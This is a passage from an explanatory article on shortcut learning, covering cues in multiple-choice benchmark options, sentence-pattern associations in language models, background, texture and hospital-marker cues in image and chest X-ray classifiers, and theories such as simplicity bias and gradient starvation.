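| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Options only, after training (%) |
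|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for it, which raised the number of options per question from four to ten and cut the score for guessing from 25% to 10%. But the options-only model did slightly better on it than on MMLU, presumably because the machine-written options are recognisable. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce such problems, and the trained model did even better on it.

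These scores measure how much information about the answer the options contain, which is more than most models use. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also beat chance with only the options, but much longer reasoning didn't significantly improve their scores.

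Some cues are crude, such as the length of an option or a single word in it. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the benchmark's makers report finding both in their own questions. The right answer was the longest option in over 55% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. "Always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in right ones. After the makers lengthened 136 wrong options, the right answer was still the longest 43.2% of the time. Choosing the longest option would therefore still work much better than guessing, though the makers consider this tolerable because the strategy now fails more often than it succeeds.

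Models respond to the length of answer options even when they have everything else they need to answer. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on identifying birds and dogs. Adding descriptions to only the right option or only the wrong options shifted accuracy consistently.

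### How much the options are worth

Removing the answer options from a benchmark also removes any cues in them. In answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues propose, the model answers in its own words, and a second model decides whether the response agrees with a reference answer. They compared this with multiple choice on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check. Answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the program and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice erred mostly by giving credit when the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer.

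Answer matching doesn't suit many exam questions, because they make sense only with their options ("Which of the following..."). Chandak and colleagues removed questions that weren't specific enough or had several possible answers, which was more than half of them. They didn't test whether a model could get vague answers marked correct.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 current models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options, the largest drop measured recently. Not all 31 points should be attributed to shortcuts, because they didn't first remove questions that can't be answered without their options, and recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, even for someone who knows the subject. They also found that the best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from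 the options alone, by memory or by inference.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) keep the options but make elimination harder. They combine the options from several questions about the same text into one list and ask the model to match each question to its answer. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, but one that relied on ruling out three poor alternatives now has many more to rule out.

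Eltahir and colleagues tested models with a longer list of answer options on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The strongest model they tried, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. When they filled the longer list with answers to questions about other passages, every model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the length of the list was not itself the difficulty.

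Weaker models seem to gain most from the multiple-choice format. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also found this, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 11 points higher on multiple choice than on free responses and GPT-4o mini 21 points higher. Not all of this gain is shortcut learning, because ruling out options can take real knowledge. But the uneven gains undermine the common defence that flawed multiple-choice questions help all models equally and so don't change their ranking. The makers of the geoscience benchmark also offer this defence. On QuALITY, however, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Gemma 3 12B on ordinary multiple choice but lower when the options were pooled.

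### Sentence patterns and subject areas

The cues so far belong to particular benchmarks, and more careful writers could avoid at least some of them. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for a shortcut that a model could learn in general training and bring to any test. Texts about a subject tend to repeat certain sentence patterns, so a model might learn to associate a pattern with a subject and answer from that association even when the words don't make sense. In their example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which have the same sequence of parts of speech.

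Researchers tested whether language models learn to associate sentence patterns with particular kinds of facts. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or who directed a film, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. They then trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an openly available language model, on 21,606 examples. The largest completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern and 40% in a pattern used for another kind of fact. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern barely changed the score (93%).

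So the pattern could outweigh the meaning of individual words, but it couldn't make up for losing all meaning. The score was only 13% when random words filled the pattern, as in the Paris example.

It is less certain whether existing models have learned such associations. Shaib and colleagues tested several models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following training examples whose prompts follow fixed templates. One task was to judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. When they replaced words in its prompts with synonyms, OLMo 2 scored 85% with templates they counted as belonging to the task's usual domain and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

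The researchers describe the GPT-4o result as speculative because they couldn't confirm that it had trained on FlanV2. The way they sorted the templates is also a problem. They counted a template as part of the usual domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as outside it if the model had answered wrongly. A model that was merely sensitive to phrasing would probably show a drop too, since templates that had failed once would tend to fail again with a word or two replaced by synonyms. The planted experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which pattern belonged to which subject.

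## Backgrounds, textures and hospital marks in image datasets

Image datasets can contain artefacts even though nobody composes a photograph with the right label in mind, as crowd workers composed hypotheses for SNLI. A photograph of an animal also shows where the animal stood, and an X-ray contains a good deal of information about the machine that took it. A network can use any of this information if it correlates with the label.

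### Cows on beaches and coyotes at new cameras

The often-cited example of the cow on a beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), where the evidence is three photographs run through a commercial image tagger. For cows on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph taken at the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs can't show how often such failures happen, or that the missing grass caused them.

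The paper's experiment used pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in one place to photograph whatever sets off a heat or motion sensor. Each camera's pictures therefore have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses what to include. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network to tell 15 kinds of animal apart using pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten locations on different days and on pictures from nine new locations.

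The network misclassified 19.06% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones. The overall mix of animals was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

The mix of animals, however, varied a lot between locations, so a network could learn to associate a particular hillside with coyotes. To test the effect of the surroundings, Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals, which removed most of the background, and trained again. The error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. This roughly halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations.

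So the background can't be the whole explanation. New locations also bring different lighting, camera models and viewing angles, and a network that ignored the background could still fail on a bobcat seen from an unfamiliar angle. The experiment is strong evidence that a test at familiar locations overstates how well a network will do elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the network was using the background as a shortcut. Researchers still use these pictures to test transfer between places, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the African savanna, a much bigger change of scene than Beery and colleagues tested.

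### A cat with elephant skin

Even with the background gone, a network may recognise an animal by its surface and pay little attention to its form. A common view in the 2010s was that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put this to the test two years before the same lead author's general account of shortcuts. (CNN is short for convolutional neural network.)

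The researchers first showed people and four networks silhouettes and edge drawings of objects, and the networks did much worse than the people. This could mean that the networks relied on texture, but networks also tend to do badly on any kind of picture they haven't trained on. The researchers therefore made fairly natural-looking pictures in which the shape suggested one category and the texture another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures such as fur. They combined these by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant.

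All four networks had correctly classified every photograph and texture that went into these "cue-conflict" images. A network that answered "elephant" could therefore recognise the cat in the original photograph. The human participants saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all the answers that matched one of the two cues:

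shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network sees 1,200 cue-conflict images and gives the shape's category for 200, the texture's category for 600 and something else for 400. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, although it named the shape in only a sixth of the images. The measure excludes images where the network named neither the shape nor the texture, so it doesn't show how often that happened. The researchers said that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks.

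People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among networks trained on ImageNet, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, got a similar result by filling silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects. Shape seemed to play some role when the network classified man-made things, but little or none when it classified animals.

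Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues report results for a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an animal's outline. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's test images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A high score on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises whole shapes.

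The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these images, the patch network reached only 10.0% accuracy on them, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. This ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% on the cue-conflict images, up from 22% with training on the original images. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training data.

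### Texture or local shape

Critics of the cue-conflict test have raised some good objections. Style transfer repaints the whole picture, including the white background, so the images contain much more texture than shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that when researchers made the background white again and then gradually restored its texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as the background texture grew stronger. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves found a weaker texture bias in a control experiment with textured silhouettes on plain white.

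Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add two objections. First, some of the textures also contained shapes. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies of the object side by side, so a "bottle texture" is full of bottle outlines. Second, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories' silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. The icons can hardly explain the whole human result, though, because people told to go by texture still leaned substantially towards shape.

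Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a different question: how much accuracy remains when one cue is damaged and the others are left mostly alone? They used 800 ImageNet photographs. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts the object's overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. A smoothing filter reduces texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. These are the percentages of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept:

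| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

CLIP learned from images paired with text. The version here is a transformer, an architecture that can directly relate distant parts of an image.

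Disrupting local shape reduced ResNet-50's performance by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But some of the larger drop for shape may reflect a harsher treatment. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

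Comparing people and networks within a column is safer, since they all saw the same pictures. Both shuffling and smoothing fine detail lowered the basic ResNet-50's performance much more than people's. Both papers conclude that networks of that generation depended on small-scale patterns more than people do. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether to call those patterns texture or local shape.

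Researchers also disagree about where the dependence comes from. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data won't fix it. This is hard to reconcile with the results for ResNet-50. Without any change of architecture, a modern training recipe raised the accuracy it kept under the 6 by 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%, and training on repainted images nearly quadrupled its shape bias. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) also reports more shape-based responses from trained networks than from untrained ones.

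Newer models have narrowed the gap in some tests. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes pairs of images that have the same local texture but show different objects because their parts are arranged differently. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects. The best of the 86 models were transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text.

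In a study of more than 200 networks that separated shape, texture and internal detail, people still beat every network at identifying objects from their overall shape, according to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026). Biyu He of New York University led the study, which *iScience* published on 17 September 2026. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) also describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are, based on a set of 120,000 images of computer-modelled objects with substituted textures.

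A survey of existing networks shows that none of them has closed the gap, but it can't establish Voss's claim that the gap is structural and not fixable.

These findings don't contradict Burgert and colleagues. Damaging an object's overall shape while leaving everything else intact tests whether a network needs that shape, whereas keeping only the shape tests whether the network can use it. A network can therefore do about as well as people when the outline is scrambled, as CLIP did, and still do worse than them when only the outline remains.

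### Recognising the hospital

In medical images, a network can use marks that have nothing to do with the patient's body. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a patient-care network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

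Studies like this usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model can get a good AUC knowing only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose the test set looks like this:

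| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Hospital B | 10 | 800 | 1.2% |

The model gives every X-ray from hospital A the same high score and every X-ray from hospital B the same low score. There are 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 ways to pair an X-ray with pneumonia and one without. In 90 × 800 = 72,000 pairs, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 90 × 200 + 10 × 800 = 26,000 pairs, both are from the same hospital and tie. In the remaining 10 × 200 = 2,000 pairs, the model gets the order wrong. Its AUC is therefore

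(72,000 + 26,000/2) / 100,000 = 0.85.

Within hospital A or hospital B, the same model has an AUC of exactly 0.5 because it gives every patient there the same score, so it would be useless to a doctor at either one.

Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their real test set from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and it scored 0.861. A network they had trained on X-rays from both places scored 0.931 on the same test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part alone and 0.733 on the NIH part. Its combined score was higher than its score on either part because telling the hospitals apart also raises the score on the combined test.

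On the Indiana X-rays, the network scored 0.815, well below 0.931 but no lower than its scores within the two hospitals where it was trained. The researchers present the drop as a failure to generalise, but the network could apparently still rank patients within a single hospital system about as well as before, an ability the 0.931 had never measured.

This alone doesn't prove that the network had learned to use the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment in which only the disease rates differed. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided. The AUCs were:

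| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | New X-rays from both | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates became more unequal, its scores at the training hospitals rose, while its scores in Indiana were all lower than with equal rates. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the rise at the training hospitals is clear.

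A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

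Shortcuts can also arise within a single hospital. A network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. Their pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the differences in the images only after inspecting them by hand.

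### When the source gives the whole answer

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme version of this. Several groups of researchers, working in a hurry, got X-rays of patients with the disease from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset. Its 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection, mostly of figures from scientific papers. Its 112,120 negative X-rays were the NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used, all taken by 2015. If the two sources are treated as the hospitals in the two-hospital example, their disease rates were 100% and 0%, so a model that identified only the source would have an AUC of 1.

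They also built a second dataset that seemed safer, with both positive and negative X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. The negatives came from one hospital there and the positives from several, at different times. Networks trained on each dataset got these AUCs, according to DeGrave and colleagues:

| Training data | New X-rays from the same dataset | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
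| Mixed online sources and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks trained on the mixed sources lost about half of their advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5, when tested on the other dataset. Those trained on the Valencia data lost more, even though that data had looked better controlled.

The drop could have had a cause other than shortcut learning. Authors tend to publish X-rays that show a disease clearly, while some of the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, and still found a drop.

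The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker from the positive image raised the model's estimate that the healthy patient had COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The marker from the negative image had less effect. The model still put the sick patient's chance of having the disease at almost 99%, so it must have been using other features too. Some of these may have been medical. When the researchers trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, it altered the markers and the edges of the image, but it also clouded the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease.

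DeGrave and colleagues estimate that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They measured a loss of half the performance on the other dataset. They infer that some of the remaining performance could also come from shortcuts, because the patient's position in the picture differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both datasets.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, for purposes that remain unclear. The greater harm was wasted work. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as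 a major reason.

Better data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut. The programs showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the programs don't test for.

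### Accidents of collection and regularities of the world

The left-right markers are linked to diagnosis only by accident, because someone combined two collections. No disease makes a technician use a different marker. The COVID-19 data had the same kind of accidental link, because its sick and healthy patients came from entirely separate sources.

The difference in pneumonia rates is partly real. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and such patients have pneumonia more often. But the labelling software also raised the rate by counting a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sites used stricter labelling.

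Some background cues are also more general than others. Animals prefer certain habitats wherever they live, but a particular rock is associated with coyotes only at the place where a biologist put the camera.

Of these cues, texture is arguably the one most truly tied to the object, since real elephants have elephant skin and real cats don't. Relying on texture is still risky, because noise, rain and snow distort fine detail more than outlines. Geirhos and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 trained on repainted images handled almost every distortion they tried better than the ordinary one did, with the exception of blurring. For other tasks, texture may be most of what there is to recognise. Burgert and colleagues found that networks classifying aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than networks classifying ordinary photographs, presumably because a field or a residential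 area has no characteristic outline.

Testing a model at a different hospital is a good way to expose its reliance on cues that come from how the images were collected, because the new hospital will have different tokens and scanners. It works much less well for cues that are present at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled with the condition show the tube, so a network can learn to rely on it. The network might do well at any hospital that uses this treatment and still miss the condition in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

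## Why training settles on the shortcut

A rule that looks for the chest tube and a rule that looks for the collapsed lung can both fit most of a network's training X-rays. Training lowers a number called the loss, so which rule the network learns depends partly on how much the intended rule would reduce the loss. For visual question answering, a short calculation gives this amount exactly. The result also depends on how training searches for a low loss, which competing theories explain differently.

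### What it costs to ignore the image

Models that choose among answers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss on an example is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 bits when *p* is 1, 1 bit when *p* is 1/2 and 3 bits when *p* is 1/8. The training loss is the average over all examples.

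Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 87% of the questions of some kind, roughly as with the VQA v1 questions that begin "Do you see a", and that a model sees only the question. If it gives "yes" a probability of 60%, its average loss is 0.81 bits. If it gives "yes" 99%, the loss is 0.88 bits, because each "no" becomes very expensive. At 87% the loss is 0.56 bits, and no other probability does better. This minimum is called the entropy of the answer:

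H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The conditional entropy H(A|Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the question, and H(A|Q,V) is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the image. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V),

which is how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer.

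*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compares two models. The best model that uses the image gives every answer its true probability given the question and the image, so its loss is H(A|Q,V). The best model that ignores the image uses the true probability given the question alone, so its loss is H(A|Q). Ignoring the image therefore raises the loss by exactly I(A;V|Q).

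If the image always determines the answer, H(A|Q,V) is zero. The image then provides 0.56 bits of information about the answer to a question where "yes" is right 87% of the time, compared with 1 bit for a balanced question. For a question like "Is there a clock", where "yes" is right 98% of the time, it provides only 0.14 bits. The information lost by ignoring the image across a whole dataset is the average over its questions. If the wording determines the answer to nine questions in ten and the tenth is balanced, that average is only 0.1 bits per question.

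Ahmed and colleagues argue that when ignoring the image raises the training loss this little, the loss can't be used to tell whether a model relies on the image. The size of the increase varies widely between kinds of data. In the ten domains they studied, the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, though they caution that accuracy doesn't directly measure how much information the image adds.

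This result only partly explains why training settles on the shortcut. Whenever the image adds information, the best model that uses it has a lower loss than any model that ignores it, and 0.56 bits is not trivial. A perfect search with unlimited data would find that best model, but real training starts from particular weights (the adjustable numbers in a network), changes them in small steps and eventually stops. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this process favours the text in vision-language models, because developers usually start from a language model that already predicts text well.

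### Simple rules first

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples for each step. It tends to find simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers had mostly considered this bias helpful because a simple rule is less likely to overfit.

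*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to form a boundary between two classes. When each example is a single number, one cut separates the classes if one is always negative and the other always positive. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, separating them takes four cuts.

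Researchers built examples out of 50 numbers, one simple and 49 of the five-band kind. Any one of the numbers was enough to determine the class. After training several types of network, the researchers replaced the simple number with random values, and the networks did no better than guessing. When they randomized the other 49 instead, the predictions didn't change. The networks were able to learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples once the researchers removed the simple number.

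A second experiment used pictures that each showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four large image networks reached 100% accuracy, and randomising the photographs had no effect on their answers. One of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In both experiments the simple feature predicted the class perfectly, so a network didn't need any other. Shah and colleagues also tried a simple number that predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time, alongside seven-band numbers that always did. The networks still ignored the bands and scored about 95% on new examples, even after a search over SGD settings. Simplicity bias here lowered accuracy even on an i.i.d. test, though a developer who didn't know that 100% was possible would probably have been satisfied with the score.

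A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and changed one pixel in every training image, using the same position and colour throughout a category. A network's accuracy on normal test images fell from 94.01% with ordinary training to 15.56% with training on the altered images, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained on the original photographs classified 99.52% of the altered training images correctly. A good solution was therefore available, but training on the altered images reached one closer to the network's starting weights.

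These datasets are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that without a general definition of a "feature", researchers have to build data in which the features are obvious. Some evidence also comes from more natural images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textures relied on a few coarse patterns, even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

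Networks may not ignore everything but the simplest feature, though. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and vehicles, takes the most important components of the trained networks as their features, and finds that the networks do attend to the vehicles. This and the earlier result could both hold, because a network could carry information about the vehicle internally while its answer depends only on the digit.

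### How one feature stops another from being learned

Simplicity bias describes which features a network learns first, but it doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the others later. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a mechanism and named it gradient starvation. Cross-entropy loss produces large gradients on examples the model gets wrong and very small ones on examples it confidently gets right. Once one feature is enough for the model to get an example confidently right, that example contributes little gradient for learning any other feature.

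A model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Every example belongs to one of two classes, and both features always point to the correct class, the first with strength 3 and the second with strength 1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Counted as positive when it points to the right class, this total is called the margin, *m*. The model gives the right class a probability of

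p = 1/(1 + e^−m).

At each update, gradient descent raises each weight by the strength of its feature times (1 − *p*), if the step size is 1.

Both weights start at 0, so the margin is 0 and *p* is 50%. The first update raises the first weight by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the second by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The margin becomes 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5, which makes *p* 99.3%. In the second update, the factor (1 − *p*) is therefore only 0.007, down from 0.5, and the second weight barely moves. The last column shows how the second weight would have grown if the first feature hadn't existed:

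| Updates | First weight | Second weight | Probability of the right class | Second weight without the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 99.3% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.51 | 99.4% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 0.55 | 99.6% | 2.26 |

After ten updates, the second weight is about a quarter of what it would have been. Suppose the model is then given an example in which the first feature points the wrong way. The second feature still points the right way, but the model has learned too small a weight for it to outweigh the first. The margin is 0.55 − 3 × 1.64, or about −4.4, so the model gives the right class a probability of 1.2%.

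Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formalized the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength are coupled in training. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their weights.

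They also demonstrated it with points on a plane, in two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network relied only on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not change this.

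Their best-known experiment is less convincing as evidence for starvation. They coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour usually matched the label in training and usually went against it in the test. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 23.7%. But colour matched the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. Shape could match it at most 75% of the time, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits. Colour was therefore the better predictor, and even a learner with no bias would have used it.

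Pezeshki and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a network that studies a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. The network can find the best move in every game in the book by learning chess or by following the arrows. In their view, learning to follow the arrows is harmful only because training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess. They add that this effect, gradient starvation, can be useful when future examples contain the same strong feature, because a network that never learned the weak features avoids some overfitting.

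### Features that are easy to extract

In the two-feature example, the first feature won because it was three times as strong, although both predicted the class equally well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) objects that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes two distinct properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

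To vary a feature's availability separately from how well it predicted the label, the researchers generated examples from two hidden numbers and embedded both in a list of 100 values. Amplifying one of the numbers made it more available. The intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was never more predictive. They then compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. This comparison matters because the two features were correlated, so even the optimal classifier sometimes gave weight to the shortcut.

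When the features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied on it too much even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward it than shallow ones. Networks with only linear units showed little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it. Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference between linear and nonlinear units mathematically for wide two-layer networks, using several approximations.

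Size is one source of availability in images. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label. An image network relied more on the larger shape, even when it was the worse predictor. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than animals do, which may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds.

They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matches the bird. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. None of these changes made the bird a better predictor, so availability must have mattered too.

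### The pull towards wide margins

In many tasks, the intended feature completely determines the label. For example, a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, and the background adds no further information. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why a model would use a shortcut even in these tasks.

One experiment used about the simplest model there is, a weighted sum of 300 numbers. One number always equalled the label, which was +1 or −1. A second, the shortcut, was ten times as large and had the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training examples but scored below 40% on a test where the shortcut matched the label's sign only 10% of the time. Its training loss was around a billionth, so training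 hadn't got stuck.

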